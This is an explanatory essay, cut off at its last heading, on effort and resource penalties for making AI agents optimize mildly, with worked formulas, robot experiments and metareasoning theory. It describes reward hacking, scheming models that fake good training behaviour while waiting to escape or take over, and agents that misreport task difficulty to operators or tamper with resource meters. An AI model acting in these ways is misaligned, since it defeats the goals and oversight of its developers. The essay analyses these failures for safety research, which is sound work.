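# Effort, compute and resource penalties as ways to make AI agents optimize mildly

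## What an effort penalty is meant to do

An effort penalty lowers an AI agent's score according to how much computation, energy, search or other resources the agent uses. It is meant to make the agent optimize mildly, which means pursuing a goal well enough and then stopping, without searching for the most extreme way to score higher. The standard example is painting one car pink. *Mild optimization*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, describes a mildly optimizing agent that paints the car and stops, whereas an agent that does not optimize mildly goes on to fill galaxies with pink cars.

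An agent told to paint one car pink could use up whole galaxies because it can keep raising its chance of success. Suppose its score is 1 if at least one car ends up pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car earns nothing extra. The agent still can't be certain about the first one, since the paint may peel or the camera that checks the colour may be faulty. A maximizer picks the available plan with the highest expected score, so it prefers a 0.9999 chance of at least one pink car to a 0.999 chance. A spare car, a second camera or a guard on the garage might each raise the chance a little more. According to Arbital, if for every prospect there is a slightly better one that takes one more erg of energy (a ten-millionth of a joule), the agent will use up all the energy it can reach. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes the same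 behaviour in a system instructed to make only 1,000 paperclips, which spends every resource it has on making sure that it made 1,000 and that its sensors had no faults.

One repair is to use a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected score passes a fixed threshold, say 0.95. Painting one car passes, so a satisficer may well stop there. But a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success also passes, even if it consumes much of the galaxy, and the rule gives the agent no reason to prefer the modest plan.

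An effort penalty gives the agent a reason to prefer plans that take less effort. In the simplest version, the agent ranks plans by expected score minus λ times effort, where λ is the amount of score it loses for each unit of effort. If an extra precaution raises the expected score from 0.999 to 0.9999, the gain is 0.0009. If the precaution also takes an hour of work and λ is 0.001 per hour, the penalty is larger than the gain, so the agent skips the precaution. The agent is still a maximizer, but it now maximizes expected score minus the penalty.

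### Why less effort might mean less harm

The score an agent optimizes is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. If it measured exactly what they wanted, overdoing a task would only be wasteful. But an agent can also get a high proxy score without doing the intended task, which is called reward hacking. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any messes and closes its eyes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports a real case from a production system. A change to a prompt raised the rate at which an automated judge approved the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the new prompt copied vocabulary the judge favoured. The system's precision at identifying defects, which was the real goal, did not change.

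Designers have little room to write a proxy that no agent can hack. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy score can never lower the expected true score. It proves that, over the full set of policies an agent might follow, including those that choose partly at random, a proxy can be unhackable only if either the proxy score or the true score is constant. A constant score is the same whatever the agent does, so it can't guide the agent's choices.

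If the proxy fails under unlimited optimization, the other option is to optimize it less. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), named after the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people aim at it, argues for some such limit. Past a certain point, optimizing the proxy further works against the developers, and they cannot locate that point in advance, so optimizing without a principled limit risks passing it.

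The step from "less pressure" to "less effort" assumes that optimizing is a kind of search. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. An agent that searches longer examines more candidates, so it is more likely to find an exploit. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, states the intuition that reward hacking takes more "optimization pressure" to discover than the desired behaviour does. An agent that searches less should then find the honest plan and miss the harmful one. Shah and colleagues credit the idea to the 2016 paper by Taylor and colleagues, but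 expect such limits to reduce performance too much to be worthwhile.

Taylor and colleagues are more guarded. They observe that a system learning to play video games by score will switch to exploiting glitches if it finds them, and that smarter systems are better at finding them. They suggest building test games whose bugs can be exploited only through a particularly clever sequence of actions. Such games would test the intuition fairly because they make it true by construction. They also say that satisficing would work fine if the system found easy strategies before extreme ones, but they immediately add that a clever system told to make a fixed number of paperclips might consider, as its very first idea, making as many as is physically possible.

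So the intuition assumes that a search finds good plans before bad ones, and that bad plans take more effort to carry out. Both assumptions can be false. A robot does less work by closing its eyes than by cleaning a room. Amodei and colleagues also describe a robot that earns reward for each mess it cleans up and so makes new messes to clean, which takes more work than doing the job honestly. An effort penalty would discourage making new messes, but it would make closing its eyes even more attractive to the first robot. Wahi makes the general point that a model whose behaviour changes only slightly can still reach an exploit if one is close to where it started.

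An everyday version of the argument probably explains much of the proposal's appeal. *Laziness in AI*, a post on an online forum, points out that no lazy person has ever tried to take over the world, whereas lazy people are often nice and willing to answer questions. The post proposes harsh penalties for hard work, especially immediate hard work. Half of the agent's possible score would depend on staying under a work threshold during the first hour, half of the remainder on the second hour, and so on, so an agent that stayed under the threshold for three hours would have secured 87.5% of the score. Any ambitious plan that required intense early effort would forfeit most of the score before it achieved anything.

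Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss the analogy in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, part of the online supplement to their book on the dangers of superintelligent AI. They grant that we needn't fear that a person who only relaxes in the sun will become a tyrant, but they doubt that such a person is easily satisfied. They suggest that someone with no vast ambitions, if offered a reliable genie, might be talked into wiping out malaria. A lazy person might also welcome the chance to create a harder-working servant. Human laziness is reassuring largely because humans have to work hard to make large changes to the world, which may not be true of a more capable agent.

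### Where the limit sits and what it charges for

A limit on effort can be part of the agent's own score, as with the λ above. Kinniment (2022), in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, examines this version for agents whose computation is a physical part of the environment they act on, so the score can refer to that computation. Searching for a better plan uses computation, so the agent has to weigh the likely gain from more searching against the penalty for it. A commenter on *Laziness in AI* suggests a version that measures effort in joules. An agent that values smiles could speak friendly words to everyone or wire up everyone's facial muscles. The wiring takes far more energy, so a lazy agent might prefer the words. Because the agent itself weighs effort against results, it can still put more work into a task that needs it, but it also has a reason to look for ways around the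 penalty.

A cap limits an agent from outside, without changing its preferences. For example, makers of computer games restrict how many moves ahead a chess program looks, so that people can enjoy playing it. Shah and colleagues describe a broader form, called bounded autonomy, in which an AI system carries out well-scoped tasks with a clearly defined set of resources. A pink-car maximizer given ten litres of paint and one afternoon still has no reason to leave any paint or time unused if using it makes success even slightly more likely. The advantage of a cap is that it does not depend on the agent's own calculations, provided that whoever enforces it can make it hold.

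The third place for a penalty is the training reward. Training adjusts a model towards whatever earned more reward, so developers can discourage computation by subtracting some reward for it. Kinniment's example is a design by the computer scientist Alex Graves for recurrent neural networks, which process their input step by step. The network outputs the probability that it will continue computing, and the training loss (the quantity that training drives down) includes a penalty for the time taken. The penalty is no longer needed after training, because the model keeps whatever habits it favoured, which may or may not amount to a general tendency not to overdo things.

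Some people hope that this last version will specifically discourage deception. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!*, another forum post, argues that penalizing the computation used during training disfavours programs that look good in training in order to pursue their own objectives later, because pretending takes extra computation. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes what that extra computation might consist of. A scheming model has to reason from its long-term aim to the conclusion that it should do well in training, and it has to keep checking whether the time has come to escape or take over. An honest model can skip both steps. The reasoning is the same as for reward hacking, with deception in place of the exploit. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a broader kind of training, with practice problems that penalize an AI for going too hard or persisting too long. They predict that in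 far more capable systems this training would produce "something like a surface patch".

What is penalized matters as much as where the penalty is applied. Penalties on computation or search steps (candidate plans examined, or moves looked ahead) mostly discourage deliberation, while penalties on spending money or materials mostly discourage action. Penalties on time or energy discourage both, because a processor and a paint sprayer both take time and draw power. Kinniment expects the distinction to blur in any real system, because it looks difficult to separate the computation used to choose a plan from the computation used to execute it. Kinniment also expects a general penalty to push the agent towards simpler and faster plans as well as less deliberation.

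The units available for measuring effort depend on where the penalty or cap is applied. A penalty in the agent's own score can cover anything the agent can predict, including the petrol for a journey it hasn't begun. A cap can cover only what someone can cut off, such as processor hours, a power supply, a bank balance or the paint. A training penalty can cover only what the training process records, and for a language model the easiest thing to record is the length of the text it writes.

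None of these units measures impact, meaning how much the agent's actions change the world. Wahi notes that a one-line instruction can substantially alter a language model's behaviour, while a long addition may hardly affect it. A chess program may examine millions of positions to move one piece. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) aims to limit impact directly, with an AI that makes a few more paperclips and otherwise does nothing disruptive. But Arbital points out that such an agent could still try as hard as possible to reduce its side effects to zero, and so break an impact measure that had only a subtle flaw. Arbital recommends seeking both low impact and mild optimization.

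An effort penalty faces four difficulties in making an agent mild. First, some extreme plans take little effort, so the penalty permits or even favours them, as it would with the robot that closes its eyes. Second, an agent can keep its own effort low by getting something else to do the work. Third, Taylor and colleagues wrote that it was not yet clear how to measure optimization, and a count of joules or search steps is a proxy that can be exploited like any other. Finally, the penalty rewards efficiency, so training under it may produce an efficient agent that still pursues extreme plans.

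## Putting a price on energy and other resources

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in Arbital that the pink-car agent will use all the energy it can reach. His argument assumes only that for every prospect (a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each), there is a better one that takes one more erg. Suppose the best plan so far uses 1,000 ergs. Then some plan that uses 1,001 ergs ranks higher, another that uses 1,002 ranks higher still, and so on. No plan that leaves reachable energy unused can rank highest, so a maximizer uses all of it, however small each improvement is.

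The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a case much like the 1,000 paperclips in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 12*, a post for an online reading group on the book, summarizes it. An agent asked for ten paperclips has apparently made them, but it keeps checking because it can't rule out that it hallucinated them or falsely remembers making them. It also has a reason to build more equipment for checking.

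Yudkowsky's assumption can fail for a particular agent. If the car has to be pink by six o'clock, energy that arrives at seven is useless, and *Superintelligence 12* notes that short time horizons make long-term investment in infrastructure less valuable. Extra effort can also make a pink car less likely, because an agent that seizes a power station to protect the car may provoke people to switch the agent off. But that risk deters only an agent that people could stop, and an agent with a six o'clock deadline can still use everything it can reach before then.

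A person who has counted ten paperclips twice usually stops, because they have other things to do. An agent with a single goal has no other use for its energy, so it loses nothing by checking again. An effort penalty changes that by lowering the agent's score as it uses more energy.

### How the price and the stakes set the effort

Let V be the score the agent gets for success, P its probability of success and E the energy it uses. With λ as the price of each unit of energy, the agent maximizes

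V · P − λE.

A penalty of λ per unit of energy sets a firm limit on how much the agent should use. Success is worth at most V, so any plan that uses more than V/λ units scores below zero, which is worse than doing nothing. The limit holds however energy affects the chance of success, provided that the penalty covers all the energy the agent uses.

How much the agent spends below that limit depends on how quickly the returns diminish. Suppose each unit of energy cuts the chance of failure to a tenth, so that P = 1 − 10^(−E). One unit gives a 90% chance of success, two units 99% and three units 99.9%. If V is 1 and λ is 0.01, the second unit adds 0.09 to the score and is clearly worth its price. The third adds only 0.009, slightly less than it costs. If the agent can use fractions of a unit, it stops where the gain from a little more energy equals the price. The gain per unit at any point is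 2.303 · V · 10^(−E), where 2.303 is the natural logarithm of 10, so the best amount of energy is

E = log₁₀(2.303 · V/λ).

With V = 1 and λ = 0.01, the effort is about 2.4 units, which leaves a 0.4% chance of failure. With λ = 0.000001, it is about 6.4 units. Making λ 10,000 times smaller adds only four units of effort, so in this example the designers could get λ badly wrong without much harm.

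In other tasks, the chance of failure falls more slowly as the agent uses more energy. Suppose it falls as 1/(1 + E), so that nine units reduce it to 10% and 99 units reduce it to 1%. The best amount of energy is then √(V/λ) − 1, which is 9 units at λ = 0.01 and 999 units at λ = 0.000001.

Both formulas depend only on the ratio of V to λ, so multiplying V by 10,000 has the same effect as dividing λ by 10,000. For example, painting a car might be worth 1 to the agent and stopping an epidemic 10,000, with the price λ set at 0.01. If each unit of energy cuts the chance of failure tenfold in both tasks, the agent will use 2.4 units on the car and 6.4 on the epidemic. With the slower returns, it will use 9 units on the car and 999 on the epidemic. So a price that keeps an agent mild on small tasks may not restrain it on important ones.

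OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, a set of tools for studying safety in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error for reward), illustrates the same problem with the example of a self-driving car. The car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If developers fix the fine at the start and the pay per trip is high enough, the car may not learn to avoid collisions.

Some of this flexibility is desirable, since most people would want an agent to work harder on an epidemic than on a car. But a flaw in the proxy may also do more harm on the important task, where the agent optimizes hardest. Designers could set λ for each task in proportion to V if they knew V beforehand. Knowing V is easy if they wrote the score themselves and much harder if the agent acquired its goals in training.

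### When the price is too high

A price can also be so high that the agent does nothing. In the example with tenfold returns, this happens once λ exceeds 2.303 · V, because the penalty for using even a small amount of energy is then larger than the value it adds. As λ rises towards that point, the agent's effort falls smoothly to zero.

Many tasks, however, take some energy before success is possible at all, which makes the change abrupt. Suppose the agent needs one unit of energy to fetch the paint before it has any chance of success, and every further unit cuts the chance of failure to a tenth, as before. With V = 1 and λ = 0.47, the best plan uses about 1.7 units and succeeds about 80% of the time. Raising λ by 2%, to 0.48, makes every plan that includes fetching the paint score below zero, so the agent stays where it is and its chance of success drops to zero.

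Robots have shown this failure in simulation. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, trained a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot to move at commanded speeds. Part of its reward depended on using little energy for the distance it covered. With a weight of 1.0 on this part, the robot followed its commands and used much less energy than without it. With a weight of 1.5, the robot's speed dropped to zero whenever the commanded speed was above 1.9 metres per second. The maximum reward for matching the commanded speed is the same at every speed, but running generally takes more energy per metre than walking. A weight that suits walking can therefore be too high for running.

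Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes another experiment, in which an agent earned reward for removing patterns and was penalized for side effects. The agent faced the same kind of choice as one penalized for using energy. Below about 0.35, the exact size of the penalty made little difference. Above that, the agent soon gave up its reward altogether to avoid side effects. Safety improved only after performance had fallen, so no penalty size gave good results on both. On a different task, creating patterns, the trade-off was more gradual.

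An agent sometimes learns to do nothing even though the energy penalty is small enough to make the task worthwhile. The standard example is a simulated car in a valley whose engine is so weak that it has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. *Actor-critic versus direct policy search* (de Froissard de Broissia and Sigaud, 2016) uses a version in which the car gains 100 points for reaching the top and loses 0.1 times the square of its acceleration, which is at most 1, at each step. Even full acceleration for all 999 steps would lose only 99.9 points, so reaching the top always scores higher than standing still. But until the car has reached the top once, it receives only penalties for accelerating. De Froissard de Broissia and Sigaud note that this makes standing still a strong local optimum, meaning a behaviour that no small change improves.

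In *GEP-PG*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) measured how often a common learning algorithm escapes from this trap. They ran two variants 1,000 times each, for up to 50,000 steps per run. One reached the top in 22% of its runs and the other in 42%. A method that tried out varied movements and ignored the reward got there after fewer than 4,000 steps on average. So an agent that has learned to do nothing may never have discovered what its effort could achieve, and its inaction doesn't prove that λ is too high.

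### A price compared with a cap

If designers know V and how quickly the returns diminish, a price and a cap can produce the same behaviour. In the example with tenfold returns, a price of 0.01 and a cap of 2.4 units both lead the agent to use 2.4 units. The price and the cap lead to different behaviour when success is worth more or less than the designers expected. The table shows three equally difficult tasks in which success is worth different amounts.

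| Value of success (V) | Energy used at λ = 0.01 | Energy used under a cap of 2.4 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 6.4 | 2.4 |

The cap still limits resource use on the important task, where the price fails to. But the agent still maximizes within the cap, so it uses its whole allowance even on the trivial task.

A cap also gives the agent a reason to seek a higher one. With 2.4 units of energy, it has a 0.4% chance of failing. Removing that risk is worth only 0.004 if success is worth 1, but about 40 if success is worth 10,000. The agent might exaggerate the difficulty of the task to its operators, or look for a way around whatever enforces the limit. An agent whose score is reduced for the energy it uses has no such reason to want a larger supply, because it already stops at the point where using more would lower its score. But if its score depends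 on the meter's reading, it may have a reason to interfere with the meter.

Readers of *Superintelligence 12* proposed caps of this kind in the comments. One suggested limiting the energy the AI uses or the matter it moves, counting all activity under its control. The commenter also considered limiting the rate of use, but thought this more likely to go wrong. A rate limit would let an agent recount its paperclips forever, as long as it stayed within its daily allowance. Another commenter proposed combining limits on computation, energy and the area the AI may touch, and letting it settle for being 89% to 95% certain. This commenter added that Bostrom discusses very similar suggestions at length and concludes that constraining the AI would still be extremely difficult.

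Constrained reinforcement learning lies between the two. Designers choose an acceptable outcome, such as a maximum rate of collisions, and the training algorithm works out the trade-off that achieves it, as OpenAI explains. Applied to energy, this would mean choosing an average budget per task and letting training set the penalty weight λ. Designers would not have to guess λ, but its value would fit the tasks used in training. If the agent later meets a task with much higher stakes, λ may again be too low.

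Designers can also combine a price with a cap. The price gives the agent a reason to stop early on ordinary tasks, and the cap limits the damage if they have misjudged V.

### Where a price works well

The best evidence for resource penalties comes from robots that learn to walk. In *Sim-to-Real* (2018), the four-legged robot Minitaur earned reward for the distance it ran, minus a weight times the energy it used. Learning worked over such a wide range of weights that the researchers didn't tune the weight. *LoComposition* (2026) tested a series of energy weights on a four-legged robot that had to cross difficult terrain. Higher weights made the robot more efficient but less likely to exert itself on the hardest ground. It learned to walk at every weight tested, so the developers could choose the balance they wanted.

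In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained a robot at three speeds without specifying how it should move its legs. With the same penalty on energy use, it learned to walk at the lowest speed, trot at the middle one and bounce at the highest. In simulation, its walk used about a third as much energy per metre as a conventional controller that did not directly minimize energy.

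An energy penalty suits these robots partly because nearly all the energy they use to move can be measured. Fu and colleagues estimated it from the force and speed of all twelve motors, and the robot can't move without them. Penalizing an agent is much harder when it can get work done without the penalty counting it. The robots also had no extreme plans to choose from, so the experiments show that a penalty can remove wasted effort, but not that it can rule out an extreme plan.

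The reward from each extra unit of energy also has to diminish, or the penalty won't make the agent stop partway. Fu and colleagues' robot lost reward if it moved faster than its target speed, so it had no reason to keep accelerating. But suppose an agent earns 1 for every pink car instead of 1 for having at least one. If each car takes two units of energy and λ is 0.01, every car adds 0.98 to its net reward, so the agent paints all the cars it can reach. If λ is above 0.5, it paints none. No value of λ makes it stop at one car, because the second adds as much net reward as the first.

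Finally, to set an energy penalty, designers have to know how much reward and energy are at stake. Fu and colleagues set the reward for staying upright in proportion to the target speed, so the robot earned more reward on the runs that took more energy. Liang and colleagues report that a fixed energy weight usually works only within a narrow range of speeds, so they measured energy relative to the distance covered.

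Even a well-tested energy penalty may not carry over to another machine. *Energy-Efficient Gait Adaptation via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) reports that one training method worked on the Go1 robot with energy weights of up to 1.0, but at a weight of 0.5 the larger AlienGo saved so much effort that it walked in a crouch. A penalty can also be too high for training to work at all. In *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), weights of 3 to 4 cut power use by more than 30% with slightly less accurate speed, while training failed at weights above 10. Developers can find such limits by trying several weights and watching the robot, but not for a task with far higher stakes than any they have tested, where too low a weight could let the agent do serious harm on its first attempt.

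## Putting a price on thinking: rational metareasoning

In the walking experiments, training set the balance between speed and energy, so the robot didn't have to work it out. An agent penalized for thinking may have to find that balance itself, by judging whether another minute of planning would help enough to outweigh the penalty. That judgment also takes thought. Metareasoning is deciding how much to think, and about what, before acting. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists had studied it for decades by the time Megan Kinniment suggested, in June 2022, that penalizing an agent for thinking might make it milder.

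### Good enough, and worth the thought

Satisficing began as a theory of how people choose. Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), objected to the textbook "economic man", who can put a value on every possible outcome and picks the best option. Simon saw no evidence that people make, or could make, these computations when a choice is at all complex. He proposed that people look for an option that meets an "aspiration level" and take it.

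Simon's example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Simon pointed out that offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each one before he sees the next. A threshold is then a sensible way to decide, even though an economist might object that it misdescribes what the seller wants, since he would rather have $25,000 than $16,000. The remaining problem is how to set the threshold rationally.

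Accepting any option that meets a threshold also reduces how much an agent has to think. Simon estimated that eight moves by each side in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ variations. By looking only for a clearly winning line, he cut the number he had to examine to fewer than 100 in each of two positions. He pointed out that someone who searches this way doesn't need to estimate how much effort it would take to get more information.

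In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage raised a puzzle about the cost of thinking, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes. Suppose you must bet on a remote digit of π. Standard decision theory assumes that you know everything that follows logically from what you already know, so to comply with it you would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that this would lead to paradox, but couldn't prove it. One likely source of trouble is a regress. To decide whether to compute the digit, you have to estimate the computation's cost and benefit, but that estimate also takes thought, so you would first have to decide whether it was worth making.

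The mathematician I. J. Good called this idea Type II rationality. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), quote his definition of it as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs", where utility is the score an agent cares about. An agent with Type I rationality also maximizes expected utility but ignores the resources its reasoning uses. Good's Type II agent is still a maximizer, unlike Simon's house seller.

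### The value of one more computation

Good applied this idea to chess programs. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) applied it to a medical emergency. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has difficulty breathing, and an automated assistant must recommend whether to put her on a ventilator. Delay may bring on cardiac arrest if her lungs are failing, but using the ventilator when they aren't may mean a long hospital stay and a high risk of dying from something like pneumonia. The assistant should recommend the ventilator if the probability of respiratory failure exceeds a threshold. Computing for longer makes its estimate of that probability more precise, but makes the treatment less effective if she needs it. Horvitz and colleagues define the expected value of computation as the expected improvement in the decision minus the loss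 caused by the extra computation.

Russell and his colleague Wefald turned this into a rule for choosing individual computations, which *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) sets out. Suppose an agent is comparing several plans and currently expects plan i to score μᵢ. If it stops thinking now, it will pick the plan with the highest estimate. A further computation would change the estimates to μᵢ′, which the agent doesn't know yet. If the computation costs c, and the agent could do only this one before acting, its value is

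VOC = E[maxᵢ μᵢ′] − maxᵢ μᵢ − c,

where E is the average over the results the computation might have. The full definition also takes in whatever later computations the first one makes worthwhile. The agent keeps computing as long as some computation has a positive value, then stops and acts. The cost c does the same job here as the price λ did for energy.

Suppose the agent that has to paint a car pink estimates that spray paint has a 90% chance of success and a brush 85%. A calculation has a 10% chance of revealing that the brush would succeed 99% of the time, and otherwise reveals that the brush is slightly worse than it looked. The agent would switch to the brush only in the first case, where its chance of success rises by 0.09, so the expected gain is 0.009. It should do the calculation if c is below 0.009. If a calculation can't change which plan the agent picks, it isn't worth doing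 for any positive c, however much the agent would learn from it.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) prove in *Selecting Computations* that an agent following the best possible policy does, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information (what it would gain by learning at once how good every plan is) divided by c, the cost of each computation. For some problems, they also prove a limit that holds in every case. Suppose one plan is known to work half the time, and another has an unknown success rate, with all rates equally likely. The agent can simulate the second plan as often as it likes. The best policy never runs more than 22 simulations if each costs 0.01, or more than 247 if each costs 0.001.

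Some problems have no such limit. In a version of the example where the untried plan works either one third or two thirds of the time, each simulated success doubles the odds in favour of the higher rate, and each failure halves them. If the penalty for thinking is small enough, the agent keeps simulating while the numbers of successes and failures stay nearly equal. This can go on for any length of time, though long runs are exponentially rare. A penalty on thinking therefore limits the average amount of thought but not the worst case. Hay and colleagues note that designers can add a deadline or a budget to the model, which does limit the worst case.

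An agent that gets better at metareasoning may think for longer under the same penalty. The simplest way to apply the formula is to assume that the next computation will be the last. This one-step rule tends to stop too early, because changing one's mind often takes more than one computation. Suppose the known plan works 70% of the time and the untried one could again have any success rate. One simulated success raises the untried plan's expected rate only from 50% to 67%, which isn't enough to change the choice, so an agent using the one-step rule doesn't simulate at all. Two successes in a row, which happen a third of the time, would raise it to 75%, a gain of 0.05 over the known plan. With a penalty of 0.001 per simulation, the attempt is clearly worthwhile. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule continues, the best policy continues too, so an agent that switches to the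 best policy never stops sooner than it would have under the one-step rule.

### From single decisions to whole programs

Type II rationality doesn't escape the regress. Russell and Subramanian point out that choosing what to think about takes time and is often harder than the original decision. A chess program that worked out the ideal set of positions to examine before each move could spend far longer on that than on choosing the move. In practice, chess programs have to use a rough rule, such as a limit on how far they look ahead. But an agent that is supposed to find the ideal deliberation for each decision can't easily justify using such a rule.

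Russell and Subramanian solve this by choosing the agent's whole program at once. Take a machine M and the set L of all programs it can run. Let V(l, M, E) be the average score that program l earns on M across the environments E that the designer expects. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if its program is

l\* = argmax V(l, M, E), taken over every l in L.

In other words, no other program would do better on that machine. The score depends on what the agent does and when, so the time a program spends on metareasoning already counts against it. If a chess program spends so long deciding what to compute that it runs out of time, it gets the score for a lost game.

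The regress stops because the program doesn't have to contain a justification for how it allocates thought. A rough rule belongs in the program if programs with that rule score best. Russell and Subramanian's example is a computer with eight megabytes of memory playing tournament chess. Only a finite number of different programs can run on it, so at least one of them must have the best expected results. This moves the difficulty from the agent to its designer, who has to find that program. Russell and Subramanian admit that they can't yet say which one it is.

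They work out simpler cases in full, using a machine that reads addresses on letters and sorts them into bins. With a fixed deadline, the best program runs the most accurate reading procedure that finishes in time. With a fixed penalty per second, it runs the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the time penalty. The deadline corresponds to the cap, and the penalty to the price. Suppose a quick procedure scores 0.90 and takes one second, while a thorough one scores 0.99 and takes five. At 0.01 per second, the thorough one is better, by 0.94 to 0.89. At 0.03 per second, the quick one is better, by 0.87 to 0.84. Under a three-second deadline, the quick one is better however much an accurate reading is worth, because the thorough one can't finish.

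Once the designer has chosen the procedure, the sorting machine just runs it, without weighing the benefits of thinking against the drawbacks. So an agent can limit its thinking without representing a penalty for it anywhere. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent, though a given design may contain one.

A bounded-optimal program still gets the highest score its machine allows, so bounded optimality isn't a form of mildness. If a larger machine can run all the same programs at the same speed, its best program scores at least as well and may go further towards extremes.

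Russell and Subramanian also mention in passing a problem with relying on a fixed penalty per second of thinking. Strictly speaking, no agent can face such a penalty forever, because utility has a finite range. For example, if an agent's score can't fall below zero, then once the penalty has used up everything the agent could gain, more thinking can't lower its score. They consider a fixed penalty a useful approximation when the time is short and the penalty is small. A penalty meant to restrain an agent over a long period would have to keep lowering the score it could get throughout that period.

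### When to stop looking for a better plan

Kinniment's post *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* applies this theory to mild optimization. It describes a slot machine that prints a ticket with a random number between 0 and 1 each time the player pays. The player can stop at any time and cash in their best ticket. In this analogy, the player is an agent deciding how long to search, the tickets are plans, and the money is computation.

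Suppose each plan's score is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and examining a plan costs c. The agent can carry out any plan it has already examined. If its best plan so far scores v, the next one has a probability of 1 − v of being better, and a better one improves on v by (1 − v)/2 on average. The expected gain from one more draw is therefore (1 − v)²/2. The agent should stop once this is no more than c, which happens when

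v ≥ 1 − √(2c).

The one-step rule is the best policy in this problem. As the best plan found so far improves, the expected gain from another draw shrinks, so a draw that isn't worth taking now won't become worth taking later.

Each draw has a probability of √(2c) of landing above the threshold, so the agent's search takes 1/√(2c) draws on average. The value of the chosen plan is equally likely to be anywhere between the threshold and 1.

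| Cost per draw (c) | Stops at a score of | Average draws | Average score of chosen plan | Chance of choosing a plan from the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.5% |
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 | 5% |
| 0.000002 | 0.998 | 500 | 0.999 | 50% |

At each of these values of c, the agent behaves like a satisficer. At c = 0.02, it almost always misses the most extreme plans, simply because it stops before drawing one. With no penalty per draw, it stops only if it draws a perfect 1. If the penalty exceeds 0.5, the average score of a plan, it doesn't search at all.

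But the threshold depends on the price of each draw. Each time that price falls by a factor of 100, the agent draws ten times as many plans and is ten times as likely to choose one from the top 0.1%. Raising the stakes a hundredfold has the same effect, just as it did with energy. An agent that is mild on today's hardware would be less mild on hardware that lowered the price of a draw, even if nobody changed its goals.

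The threshold also depends on how plan scores are distributed. When scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, even the best plan is only a little better than a good one. Now suppose that every plan scores at least 1, and the proportion scoring above v is 1/v². The average score is 2, but one plan in 10,000 scores above 100. If the best plan so far scores v, the expected gain from another draw is 1/v, so at c = 0.02 the agent keeps drawing until it finds a plan that scores at least 50. That takes 2,500 draws on average, and the plan it chooses scores 100 on average, fifty times the mean. The same penalty per draw that stopped the first agent after five draws hardly restrains this one. If a proxy gives enormous scores to a few strange plans, an agent penalized for thinking may still find it worthwhile to search for them.

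Kinniment cautions that a real agent may not know what further thinking is worth, and that the best policy for it could be less simple or less safe than satisficing. Kinniment also describes a more encouraging possibility, in which an agent with a set of puzzles to solve may become so confident in its answers that any further computation would lower its score. It would then do best to reduce its computation as far as possible, perhaps by switching itself off. The agent with one car to paint would paint the car and stop. An agent would also stop if its puzzles were too hard to be worth the computation, leaving them unsolved.

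### Costly thinking in people and language models

Humans already think under a penalty of this kind. Kinniment observes that greater intelligence would always help an animal survive if it required no resources, but brains take a lot of resources to run. The post cites research showing that people satisfice when choosing among options, and that they trade off mental effort against physical pain. Psychologists who use resource-rational analysis try to explain human judgement as a good use of limited mental resources. *Learning to select computations* belongs to this line of work, as does *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020), which treats policies for choosing computations as mathematical descriptions of strategies that a person could use. The human case shows that effortful thinking and satisficing can go together, but an AI agent might be able to redesign itself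 so that thinking takes less effort, which people can't do with their brains.

Researchers are starting to build similar rules into systems with language models. Grassi (2026), in *Mechanism-Based Intelligence*, proposes coordinating specialized agents, such as language models that plan, code interpreters, and programs that check mathematics. A central planner sends each agent a price that reflects how its action affects the whole system. Each agent also counts its own planning effort as a penalty, and stops when further planning would gain it no more than the added penalty. Grassi proves that, under certain conditions, this stopping rule is the best one for each agent given what the others do. The whole system converges on the planner's optimum if effort carries no penalty, and otherwise stops near that optimum.

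Grassi uses the stopping rule because agents can't compute the true optimum, whereas Kinniment wants agents to stop short of the optimum even when they could reach it. Grassi's guarantees also require a mathematically well-behaved objective that the planner knows, and Grassi leaves open whether that objective reflects human values. The guarantees therefore don't cover a flawed proxy, where stopping early would matter most. When developers give reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, less reward for longer working, the penalty is cruder because it applies to each extra step whether or not that step improves the answer.

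### Whether this is maximization in disguise

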